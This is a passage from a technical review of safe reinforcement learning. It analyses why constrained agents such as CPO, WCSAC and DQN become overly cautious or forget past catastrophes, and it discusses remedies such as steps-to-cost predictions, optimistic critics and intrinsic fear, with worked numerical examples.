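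They describe lowering the limit as essentially equivalent to increasing the penalty for failure. The two can produce similar behaviour, but they work differently. Suppose one policy keeps the hand still, never drops the pen and earns a return of 100, while another turns the pen, earns 5,000 and drops it in 5% of episodes. With a penalty of 1,000 per drop, the second policy loses 50 points on average and is still much better. Holding still becomes preferable only if the penalty exceeds 98,000. A cost limit of 0.01 rules out the second policy whatever its return, while a limit of 0.1 allows it and doesn't penalise its drops.

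*CSPO* (2026), which proposes another constrained algorithm, notes that penalty methods also produce either overly cautious policies or persistent violations unless they are carefully tuned. But a fixed penalty competes with the reward throughout training, while CPO can stop using the reward altogether.

This happens when the current policy exceeds the limit and no sufficiently small change would bring it back within the limit. In the version for a single constraint, CPO then makes the update

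θ_new = θ − √(2d / (b·H⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b.

θ stands for the weights of the policy, b is the gradient of the expected cost, H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy, and d is the largest change allowed. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the update only reduces the cost, as fast as d allows.

An untrained hand probably drops the pen far more often than once in 100 episodes. Under the strict limit, CPO may therefore spend much of early training on updates that teach the hand only to avoid drops. The hand can do that by holding still. It then has little room to experiment, since almost any new movement could push the cost above the limit again. The hand could get stuck this way even if every estimate of cost and reward were correct.

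The hand may therefore stay still for some reason other than overestimated risk. If no policy available to CPO can turn the pen and drop it in fewer than 1% of episodes, holding still is a correct response to an unrealistic limit. If such a policy exists, CPO failed to find it, possibly because of how it updates the policy rather than because its risk estimate was wrong.

Shared weights also play a less direct role than in a DQN. CPO keeps costs separate from rewards and estimates future cost with a dedicated network, so a drop does not lower the estimated reward for similar hand positions, though it could raise their estimated cost. CPO also trains each update on new episodes from the current policy rather than a replay buffer, so early drops can affect later training only by changing the weights and the resulting behaviour.

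To test whether early experience matters, researchers could train the hand at a limit of 0.1 until it can turn the pen, then lower the limit to 0.01. If the hand kept turning the pen within the new limit, the original failure came from its early experience in training. If it stopped moving again, the limit itself would be the more likely cause. Mani and colleagues instead used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments on the hand, because stricter limits prevented it from learning.

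### Predicting the steps to failure

Mani and colleagues propose giving the agent an explicit estimate of how close it is to failure. A separate network, the steps-to-cost model, predicts from the current state how many steps remain until the next unsafe state. It learns from episodes the agent has completed. If the hand drops the pen at step 30, the state at step 27 gets the label 3 and the state at step 10 gets the label 20. If an episode contains no failure, all its states get the highest label, called the safety horizon, which was 40 steps for the hand.

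The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, grouped into bins of four. For each state s, training minimises

−log(probability that the model gives to the observed number of steps from s).

The agent then receives these probabilities as inputs alongside the original state. The reward and the cost limit do not change. Many safety critics instead forbid actions whose estimated risk is too high.

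In the earlier example of edge cell E and path cell P, the extra inputs can halve the spillover and prevent most of the fading. Suppose the model already works well and adds the features (1, 0) to E and (0, 1) to P, making their full features (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 1). The inner product between the cells is still 0.8, but each cell's inner product with itself doubles to 2. With the step size halved to 0.25, one update at E still lowers its value to −50, but P falls only to −20 instead of −40. Training on P until its value is correct then raises E to −41.6, compared with −17.2 without the extra inputs.

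The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. The steps-to-cost model is also a neural network and starts untrained, so after the first failures it may predict danger in similar states that are safe. But it learns from observed outcomes, like Monte Carlo regression in the two rooms, so its errors at a boundary should not spread further.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty with dangers far in the future. Their example is a long single track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track is in serious danger because it cannot turn off, but the model assigns the state a low risk because the failure is many steps away. Lengthening the horizon helps only to a point. In a driving task, performance stopped improving at around 50 steps and then declined slightly. The method also does not distinguish minor from severe harm.

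Fading could also affect the steps-to-cost model, because it discards the oldest episodes when its buffer is full. Every state in an episode without a failure gets the safe label, even a state right next to a danger. Mani and colleagues do not test whether this fading occurs.

### What the predictions changed

Mani and colleagues added the predictions to four algorithms for learning under a cost limit. TRPO-PID continually adjusts the weight it gives to costs, SauteRL includes the remaining cost allowance in the state, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost. The driving task, SafeMetaDrive, is a simulation in which the agent has to follow a route through traffic without collisions. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, with their spread:

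| Algorithm | Hand: return | Hand: failures in training | Driving: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4154 ± 1798 | 6667 ± 363 | 0.088 ± 0.10 |
| CPO with predictions | 7176 ± 1392 | 4797 ± 931 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| TRPO-PID | 4809 ± 2641 | 6629 ± 445 | 0.076 ± 0.17 |
| TRPO-PID with predictions | 5963 ± 1384 | 5311 ± 741 | 0.12 ± 0.29 |
| SauteRL | 3831 ± 1783 | 9100 ± 2557 | 0.08 ± 0.09 |
| SauteRL with predictions | 4094 ± 1007 | 6316 ± 1634 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
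| CRPO | 7893 ± 2576 | 5752 ± 1146 | 0.22 ± 0.24 |
| CRPO with predictions | 8800 ± 985 | 4626 ± 447 | 0.53 ± 0.18 |

Every average improved, but the evidence that the agents became safer is stronger than the evidence that they became bolder. If the spreads are standard deviations, the reductions in dropped pens are two to four standard errors for all four algorithms. On the hand, CPO's return rose by about three standard errors, while the other three algorithms' returns each rose by less than one. In the driving task, CPO's success rate was 0.47 with a spread of 0.34, so some runs did much worse than others.

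The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the predictions did. On the hand, plain CRPO earned a higher average return than CPO with predictions, although it dropped the pen more often. The remedy still needs failures to learn from. Even the safest combination dropped the pen more than 4,600 times during training, which would be unacceptable on most real hardware.

A designer can avoid some of these failures by first training the steps-to-cost model on another task. Mani and colleagues trained it in a simulated world where the agent presses buttons, then froze it and used it in one where the agent has to reach a goal. The agent learned faster than plain CPO and met its cost limit sooner. Its final return was lower than that of an agent whose model had learned on the new task from the start, because the hazards were distributed differently, but this gap disappeared when the transferred model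 kept learning.

Further experiments hint at why the method works. When Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution of steps with a single estimate of the current policy's chance of failure, CPO did not improve. They point out that CPO's own cost estimate already contains this information. A distribution learned only from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one that also used episodes from earlier policies. The combined data cover more of the world, which seems to explain at least part of the benefit.

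Other results are more consistent with interference. In a navigation task, Mani and colleagues compared agents whose input was laser-scanner distances, depth images or colour images. The predictions raised CPO's return by 78% with the scanner, 150% with depth images and 220% with colour images. Spillover could explain this pattern if safe and dangerous states are harder to tell apart in images. But images also make every other part of the task harder to learn, and the agents with colour images still earned less than those with the scanner.

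### A test on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested the remedy on driving scenarios reconstructed from real traffic recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. They used a simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. For each dataset, they trained five constrained algorithms, with and without the predictions, on 5,000 scenarios and evaluated them on 1,000 others.

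On the Waymo scenarios, the predictions raised the success rate of four algorithms, in one case from 0.67 to 0.92. On NuPlan, they raised it for only two, and another algorithm's rate fell from 0.92 to 0.74. CPO's success rate, which had risen so much in the original study, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on Waymo and from 0.79 to 0.78 on NuPlan. Its average cost also fell, from 2.00 to 1.52 on Waymo and from 3.26 to 1.33 on NuPlan. The predictions were supposed to make agents less conservative, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that they made CPO more conservative.

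Plain CPO's starting performance may explain some of the difference. Its success rate was only 9% on the original driving task, which left a lot of room for improvement. On the Waymo scenarios it was 88%, and additional information about danger may have discouraged the agent more than it helped. The statistical tests compare agents across 1,000 scenarios, so they measure how reliably the trained agents differ but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used four random seeds.

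It is also unclear whether the CPO agent became more cautious. On the Waymo scenarios, it left the road in 21% of runs with the predictions, up from 16% without them, although leaving the road counts as a cost. A more careful agent should have left the road less often. The lower success rate may partly reflect worse driving, which success rate and total cost alone cannot distinguish from excessive caution.

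## MysteryPath, GuardedMaze and BeanFest: why a mistaken fear is not corrected

An agent that overestimates a state goes there, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates the state, it stays away and never gets the reward that would raise the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. They argue that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, including good ones.

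This bias doesn't require a neural network. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one that gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, for an average of +2. The agent keeps choosing the risky option until the average of its past rewards falls below 0, then switches to the safe option for good. Forty percent of such agents switch after a loss on the first try, and others switch later, when their losses first outnumber their gains. In total, two thirds of agents (0.4/0.6) abandon the better option. If the two probabilities are swapped, the risky option is worth −2 on average, and every agent eventually abandons it, after five tries on average.

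The agent in this example stores a separate estimate for each option. Bad luck makes one estimate too low, and the estimate stays too low because the agent then avoids that option. When estimates share weights, a safe state can also get a low value before the agent has visited it, as the path cell P does in the two-weight example.

### MysteryPath: a small cost for exploring

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows that it takes little to stop an agent from exploring. In the paper's MysteryPath task, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a visible goal along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and remember the safe steps. The agent gets +1 for reaching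 the goal, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

A second version of the task subtracts 1/128, about 0.008, for each step off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues treat the best policy as unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path, but the penalty for finding it is small, since seven falls subtract about 0.05 in total.

They trained six network architectures, five with a memory of earlier steps and one without, using PPO, an actor-critic method that learns only from recent steps of the current policy. Each combination ran for 20 million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the evaluations. E3B and NovelD are exploration bonuses, which add reward for unfamiliar observations.

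| Architecture | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every architecture stopped reaching the goal. Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero, and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. The agents still moved largely at random, but only among cells that carried no penalty. The critic's error also approached zero, because an agent that never falls and never reaches the goal gets a return of 0, and the critic correctly predicted this.

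Malegaonkar and colleagues call this a sampling failure. They report that agents without a bonus never reached the goal, so there was no reward whose value could spread to earlier states. But these agents probably did reach the goal a few times early in training. Of the 12 runs with a bonus for which the paper lists the first success, 11 reached the goal within 5,600 steps. According to the training settings, the networks received their first update only after 8,192 steps, so the bonus could not yet have changed the agents' behaviour, and agents without a bonus start out the same way. If they also had early successes, these were too rare to outweigh the falls, and once the agents stopped leaving the known cells, PPO had no new data to correct them.

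This failure probably does not require shared weights. On the island, a tabular agent would keep wandering over dry land without penalty until it found the goal. But in MysteryPath, every route to the goal includes steps that might lead off the path. A tabular agent with one entry per position and move would learn a small average loss for such steps, so it would also stop taking them. This is a prediction, because Malegaonkar and colleagues did not train a tabular agent.

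Agents can also stall without any penalty. In another version of the task, they received about 0.0008 each time they re-entered a visited cell. Moving around visited cells forever would earn at most 0.16 after discounting, far less than the +1 at the goal. Without a bonus, the success rate of the five architectures with memory still fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. These agents had no penalty to fear, so stalling alone is not evidence of fear, let alone of spillover. This also applies to the DQN that stepped back and forth on the island.

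### How the bonuses work, and what they cost

E3B rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the same episode. It describes each observation o by a list of learned features φ(o) and pays

bonus = φ(o)·C⁻¹φ(o),

where the matrix C accumulates the features seen so far in the episode. If each cell had its own feature, a cell with n earlier visits would earn about 1/n, so moving among the same few cells would soon pay very little. NovelD pays when the agent moves from a familiar observation to a less familiar one, judged over all of training, but only on the first visit in an episode.

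The average E3B bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for a fall, while the average NovelD bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty. Because both worked about equally well for GatedDeltaNet, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not need to exceed the penalty. But they compare a bonus averaged over all steps with a penalty that applies only to falls. Over 100 steps, the NovelD bonus totaled about 0.23. GatedDeltaNet with NovelD fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05. Even the smaller bonus therefore outweighed the penalty over an episode.

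Both bonuses make the agent accept failures in exchange for information. With the penalty in place, the GRU agent went from no falls per episode to 14 with E3B and 6 with NovelD. These failures are tolerable here because a fall only sends the agent back to the start. Even so, the GRU gained little from them. Its 14 falls with E3B reduced its return by 0.11 per episode, while its success rate of 0.17 added at most 0.17, and less after discounting. A network that cannot remember the path therefore loses little by staying near the start.

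A bonus can also distract the agent. When the task already rewarded each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the average success rate of the five architectures with memory from 0.49 to 0.39. In two single-seed trials without the penalty, a bonus about three times as large reduced success to zero.

A similar penalty of about 0.001 per move did not cause a collapse in MemoryS13, where the agent sees an object near the start and must later choose the matching one at a fork. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet stayed at about 0.50, the rate for guessing, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but these drops were small compared with the variation between runs.

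Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a refuge where the agent can stay without penalty. However, their description of the task includes a "done" action that carries no penalty and that they describe as a sanctuary. Another possible explanation is that the reward is easier to find. An agent that reaches the fork and guesses is right half the time, so it soon learns that moving is worthwhile. If so, a penalty-free refuge stops exploration only where the agent rarely finds the reward by chance.

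### GuardedMaze: a safe route that the agent doesn't take

In MysteryPath, the agent avoided exploring because exploring slightly lowered its reward on average. A risk-averse agent can also get stuck because it gives most weight to the worst outcomes. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues studied this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using GuardedMaze, a grid with two routes to a goal. In some episodes, a guard is present on the short route. That route has a cost of 20 with the guard and 2 without, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The agent loses one point of reward per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal.

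The cost limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 0.85·2 + 0.15·20 = 4.7 on average, which is within the limit. A risk-averse agent instead applies the limit to the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. That average is 20 on the short route and 4 on the long one, so only the long route meets the limit.

McCarthy and colleagues trained an existing risk-averse algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), ten times for each of two guard probabilities. It learned the long route in six runs when the guard was present in 15% of episodes, and in three when the guard was present in 10%. They report that the agent could get stuck taking neither route. A version that limited the average cost instead always took the short route, which its limit allowed.

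They reason that WCSAC explores the long route too little because it overestimates the route's cost, but they do not report the estimates. Spillover could produce such an error. The network receives only the agent's coordinates, so a cost of 20 at the guard could raise the estimates elsewhere in the maze. The discount factor for costs is 0.9999, so bootstrapped errors hardly shrink with distance, as in the line of states behind the wall.

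The agent could also get stuck with correct estimates. WCSAC chooses actions that maximise

estimated reward − λ·(estimated worst-case cost − 5),

where the weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. If the long route takes at least 32 steps, completing it earns 16 points more than never reaching the goal. It also costs 4 more than staying away from both routes, so whenever λ is above 4, staying away gives the higher total. Encounters with the guard could push λ that high, and the agent might stop exploring before it came down again. To separate these explanations, researchers could send the trained agent along the long route and compare its cost estimate with the true value of 4. A tabular version would then show whether any error required shared weights.

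### Optimism about uncertain costs

The remedy by McCarthy and colleagues, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), changes how the agent explores but not its cost limit. It trains several cost critics from different initial weights, two of them in the maze. Where the agent has little experience, their estimates should differ. ORAC uses this disagreement to calculate an optimistic cost:

optimistic cost = average estimate − 2·(standard deviation of the estimates).

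Suppose the two critics put the worst-case cost of the long route at 5 and 9. Their average of 7 is above the limit, so the route looks forbidden. The standard deviation is 2, and ORAC subtracts two standard deviations from the average to get an optimistic cost of 3, so the route might be acceptable. For the reward, it adds three standard deviations. It then shifts the agent's exploratory actions towards high optimistic reward and low optimistic cost, and gives costs less weight where the optimistic cost is within the limit. Once the agent has taken the long route often enough, both critics should estimate its cost at about 4. On the short route, repeated encounters with the guard should bring both estimates to about 20, and optimism then makes little difference.

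The size of the shift declines to zero over training. ORAC learned the long route in eight of ten runs with the rarer guard and in all ten with the more frequent one, where it needed 230,000 steps on average, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps, so the six successful WCSAC runs must have averaged 180,000. ORAC had the lower average because it got stuck less often, although WCSAC was faster when it succeeded.

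The method depends on disagreement between the critics, and spillover may not produce any. Both critics have the same architecture and learn from the same experience, so a cost of 20 at the guard could raise both estimates for the long route by a similar amount. If the estimates are 8.9 and 9.1, the optimistic cost is 8.8, and the agent still treats the route as forbidden. ORAC's success suggests that the critics usually disagreed enough in this maze, but larger critics trained on images may not.

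McCarthy and colleagues do not count how often ORAC exceeded the cost limit while learning the maze, so we can't tell how unsafe its exploration was there. They say that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy after training. In other tasks, the trained agents had costs similar to WCSAC's. In a simulation where the agent presses buttons among obstacles, the average cost in the worst half of episodes was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC, with a limit of 10. Under a stricter rule, which applied the same limit to the worst quarter of episodes, the averages were 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. Too much optimism can also make the final policy less safe. When the limit applied to the worst half of episodes, adding five standard deviations to the reward instead of four raised ORAC's cost from 9.6 to 13.5, although only four runs tested this change.

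### BeanFest: the same error in people

Psychologists found this asymmetry in people two decades earlier, using a computer game called BeanFest. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) showed students beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 points of energy and eating a bad one took away 10, but players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. They also lost one point per turn and "died" at zero. The 36 beans came from six regions of a ten-by-ten grid of shapes and speckles, arranged so that no simple rule separated good from bad.

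Over three rounds of the game, 88 students learned to eat fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate stayed about the same. They then classified beans as good or bad without further feedback, and correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

Missing information explains the difference between good and bad beans better than greater attention to losses does. Fazio and colleagues tested this by giving half the players in a second experiment full feedback, which included the effect that each rejected bean would have had. The difference disappeared in this group, even though losses were just as noticeable, but remained when players learned only about the beans they accepted. Presenting the game as winning points or as avoiding losses did not change the results.

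A fourth experiment varied how many points the beans were worth. Players accepted 73% of beans when good ones gave +10 and bad ones −2, but only 63% when the values were +2 and −10. The gap between what they learned about bad and good beans was also larger in the second case. The remedy in both BeanFest and MysteryPath is to make approach more attractive, though neither study tested how large a penalty must be to stop learning altogether.

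People also judged new beans to be bad more often than good. This tendency persisted with full feedback and after Fazio and colleagues adjusted for what players had learned about the original beans, so avoidance can't fully explain it. People seem to need a closer resemblance to a good example to accept something new than to a bad example to reject it. This form of generalisation is similar to penalty spillover.

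### A network that eats beans

Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, gave the same task to a small neural network, which has no human tendency to dwell on losses. The network had 22 inputs, three hidden units and one output. The inputs encoded shape and speckles so that similar beans activated overlapping inputs. An output of at least 0.5 counted as eating the bean, and the target output was 0.9 for good beans and 0.1 for bad ones. Training presented all 36 beans 5,000 times, with ten runs per condition.

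The network classified all 18 good and all 18 bad beans correctly when it received feedback on every bean. When it received feedback only on the beans it ate, it correctly classified an average of 17.5 bad beans but only 12.6 good ones. The average output for beans outside the training set also fell, from 0.53 to 0.42, so the mistaken caution extended to beans the network had never encountered.

In BeanFest, unlike in MysteryPath, generalisation is needed to create the error. Each bean always has the same effect, so a tabular learner that initially ate every bean would learn from its first taste that a good bean is good and would keep eating it. In the network, training on bad beans can lower the output for a good bean below 0.5. The agent then avoids that bean, and the error persists because the network receives no more feedback on it.

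A second version of the network chose with some randomness, so it occasionally ate beans it had rated as bad. It still recognised only 12.6 good beans on average. The average errors imply that it rated the good beans it misjudged about as low as bad beans, so it would rarely have tried them. Eiser and colleagues also point out that the network learns about groups of similar beans, so an occasional good experience with one bean may not change its rating much.

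More adventurous eating removed the error. Eiser and colleagues made the network's appetite decline more slowly as its energy rose and stay slightly above zero even at full energy. The network then recognised all the good and bad beans, even with feedback only on the ones it ate. But the added risk killed some networks early in training, before they had learned to tell the beans apart. Eiser and colleagues needed 19 attempts to get ten surviving runs, while the less adventurous version with the same feedback had no deaths. They reported results only for the survivors, so the perfect score leaves out nearly half of the runs.

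## Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole: forgotten catastrophes and the intrinsic-fear remedy

In BeanFest and MysteryPath, wrong estimates persisted because the agent stopped collecting data that could correct them. A correct low value for a dangerous state can fade for the same reason, and the agent then returns to that state. Lipton and colleagues studied such relapses in two small simulations. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, separately stores the states that precede each catastrophe and trains a second network to recognise them. It reduced relapses in both simulations, but it can also make an agent treat states that are almost always safe as dangerous.

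### A hill with a fatal edge

In the first simulation, Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill. If the player goes past either end of the hill, it falls off and the episode ends. The fall carries no negative reward, so the player loses only the rewards it would have received later.

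Lipton and colleagues compare the hill to a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. In both cases the reward keeps rising until just before the catastrophe.

The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is near 0.95, by a rough calculation. Standing closer to the edge would earn slightly more per turn, but the noise would cause many more falls.

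A DQN quickly finds a policy close to this one. As training continues, it switches to moving right everywhere and falls. In the first version of the paper, from 2016, Lipton and colleagues describe the agent as oscillating between the two policies. In every run, the number of falls per turn soon settled at a level that further training did not reduce.

The network easily loses the correct policy because that policy depends on small differences between large values. Halfway up the hill, moving right is worth about 86 and moving left about 0.7 less, if the agent behaves well afterwards and γ = 0.99. Near the edge, moving left has to have the higher value, but the data give only weak evidence for this. A step right from 0.97 ends in a fall only about 2% of the time, and otherwise ends safely at a position that usually gives more reward. Once falls disappear from the training data, no remaining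 example contradicts the network's estimate that further right is better.

The second simulation, Cart-Pole, is a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. It earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A good policy never drops the pole, yet the DQN again settled into failing at a constant rate, typically 4,000 to 5,000 times over a run.

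Lipton and colleagues also tested a variant of Sarsa, whose targets follow the agent's own policy, but it did not solve the problem. The maximum in the Q-learning target therefore probably does not cause the relapses. The recurring falls are consistent with forgetting but do not prove it, since a network could also fail to hold such small differences for other reasons. Varying the learning rate tests forgetting more directly. A tabular learner would be another useful control, and would need only 200 entries if the hill were divided into 100 cells, but Lipton and colleagues do not report testing one.

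### Why replaying the falls did not help

Suppose an agent has fallen 100 times and taken 1.1 million steps in total. If it samples batches of 32 uniformly from all those steps, a fall appears in about one batch in 340. Lipton and colleagues tried methods that sample failures more often and report that these did no better than the plain DQN. They give no numbers and do not explain the result.

A likely reason is that a replayed fall trains only the value of the final step. The agent has to turn back some distance before the edge, and the network learns the value of turning back there only through bootstrapping. The two actions also share most of their weights, so replaying a fall can lower both Q-values at the edge without making left's value higher than right's. Keeping the catastrophe in the buffer did prevent fading in the earlier example of edge cell E and path cell P, but there the edge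 had its own cell and the values only had to be correct. On the hill, the agent must correctly rank two nearly equal values.

### The intrinsic-fear algorithm

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It has the same design as the DQN apart from its output. The designer does not need to know in advance what dangerous states look like, but the program must recognise a catastrophe when it happens. Training repeats these steps:

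1. The agent chooses an ε-greedy action and stores the resulting step in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last states before it to a danger list and all earlier states of the episode to a safe list. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all its states go on the danger list.
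3. The DQN trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, using a target that includes a penalty for fear.
4. The fear model trains on a batch with half its states from the danger list, labelled 1, and half from the safe list, labelled 0.

For a step that leads to state s′ with reward r, the DQN's new target is

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′, F(s′) is the fear model's output, and λ is the fear factor. (The paper's own formula leaves out γ.) If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

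The fear factor rises linearly from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps, because an untrained classifier gives every state a score of about 0.5. With λ = 40 from the start, the agent would lose about 20 points at every step, on a hill where the reward never exceeds 1.

The method counters fading in two ways. Old catastrophes stay on the danger list and make up half of each batch for the fear model, however long ago they happened. The fear model penalizes states near the edge, which the agent still visits, so the DQN keeps receiving a penalty without another fall. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a child who learns from scolding not to run with a knife, without first stabbing anyone.

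### Results on the hill, Cart-Pole and Atari

On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5 and the fear factor to 40, which reached full strength after 1,000 steps. Five steps to the right cover about 5% of the hill, so the danger list contained mostly positions in the top 5%. In all five runs, the agent stopped falling within its first 14 attempts.

Cart-Pole was harder to set up. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did not learn. In the failed runs, the fear model's score rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. In the successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate scores gave the DQN a more useful signal, and they increased the radius to 20 so that some states would appear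 on both lists.

Their explanation is plausible because the penalty depends only on the next state. If the score is 1 everywhere in the danger zone, moving left and moving right there incur the same penalty at first, and the agent learns the way out only by bootstrapping from the zone's border. If the score rises gradually towards the catastrophe, a step towards it incurs a larger penalty than a step away from it.

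With a radius of 20, every Cart-Pole episode early in training was shorter than the radius, so every state went on the danger list and training diverged. Lipton and colleagues therefore phased in the fear factor over a million steps. With this setting, the agents failed far less often than the plain DQN.

The final version of the paper adds three Atari games and counts each lost life as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that fires at sharks and enemy submarines and must surface for air. Agents with intrinsic fear, using a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, lost lives about as often as the plain DQN but scored much higher. They seem to have had fewer catastrophes early on and accepted more of them later in exchange for more points. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear also did better than the DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the DQN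 earned no reward within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

The Atari results, averaged over three runs, are better evidence for faster learning than for safety. A fear factor of 0.5 limits the penalty to half a point per step, so an agent may do best to stay in danger if it collects enough reward there. In Freeway, the penalty probably helped because it gave the agent frequent information about the traffic, when the only reward came from reaching the far side.

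This also makes the two small simulations harder to interpret. Intrinsic fear preserves old catastrophes, but it also adds a penalty at every step of the approach, which the plain DQN never received. An agent given a fixed penalty for being above 0.95 on the hill would be penalized just as often without a fear model. If that agent also stopped relapsing, the improvement would come from the penalties near the edge, and the separate memory would matter only because the designer wouldn't need to know where the edge is.

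### How much reward the fear penalty can cost

A penalty for approaching danger changes the agent's objective, so it could change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues limit the resulting loss in their first theorem. They measure a policy by its average reward per step, which lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. Let ε be the share of time that an optimal policy for the original task spends in danger states. A policy that is optimal with the fear penalty then loses at most λ·ε of average reward in the original task.

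The proof compares the two policies in the task with the penalty:

- The original optimal policy pays at most λ at each step in a danger state, so it loses at most λ·ε on average.
- The policy that is optimal with the penalty earns at least as much there as the original policy does.
- Removing the penalty can only raise its reward, so it earns at least as much in the original task.

If an optimal policy never enters a danger state, ε is 0 and the penalty causes no loss. If it spent a fifth of its time in danger states, the loss would be at most 0.1, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and the fear factor of 0.5 used for Seaquest.

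With a fear factor of 40, the limit is much weaker. It reaches 1 when ε is 2.5%. The average reward cannot exceed 1, so no policy can lose more than that, and the theorem guarantees nothing once ε is this large. On the hill, the optimal policy's ε is probably far above 2.5%. The policy hovers around 0.95 and so spends about half its time above that position, where five steps to the right would usually end in a fall. This puts the limit at about 20.

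The agent need not lose much real reward on the hill. If it turned back at 0.90 instead of 0.95, it would earn only about 0.05 less per turn and would almost never fall. The loss is small because nothing valuable lies in the danger zone. In a task where the goal is on a ledge, the same fear factor could keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

The theorem takes the fear model as given. In practice, a classifier of this kind never outputs exactly 0, so every state carries some penalty, and with a factor of 40 even low scores are expensive. Suppose that the model gives every state on the hill a score of 0.05. At γ = 0.99, staying near 0.95 forever is worth

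(0.95 − 40·0.05)/(1 − 0.99) = −105,

while stepping off the edge costs about 39 once. The agent would do better to jump. With these numbers, a uniform score of only about 0.03 is enough to make the catastrophe preferable. The early Cart-Pole episodes, in which every state counted as dangerous, came close to this case, since the agent there could end the penalties by dropping the pole.

### Balanced batches and inflated fear

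Drawing half of each batch from the danger list keeps rare catastrophes in the training data, but it also means that the fear model's output is no longer the probability of a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues do not calculate the size of this distortion, but it follows from the way they sample. Suppose a state makes up n_d of the N_d entries on the danger list and n_s of the N_s entries on the safe list. A classifier that fits such batches perfectly gives it the score

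F = (n_d/N_d) / (n_d/N_d + n_s/N_s).

If a state appears 10 times among 100 danger entries and 1,000 times among 100,000 safe entries, a catastrophe followed soon after 10 of its 1,010 visits, or about 1%. The state makes up 0.1 of the danger entries and 0.01 of the safe entries, so the formula gives it a score of 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. With a fear factor of 40, the penalty for a visit is about 36 points, whereas a score equal to the true frequency would give a penalty of only about 0.4.

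The next two rows of the table show what happens if the agent then survives 900,000 more steps before another catastrophe adds five danger entries from other states.

| Situation | Danger entries | Safe entries | True frequency | Score | Penalty at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 10 of 100 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 0.99% | 0.91 | 36 |
| Agent keeps visiting the state safely | 10 of 105 | 10,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 0.90 | 36 |
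| Agent avoids the state | 10 of 105 | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.99% | 0.99 | 40 |

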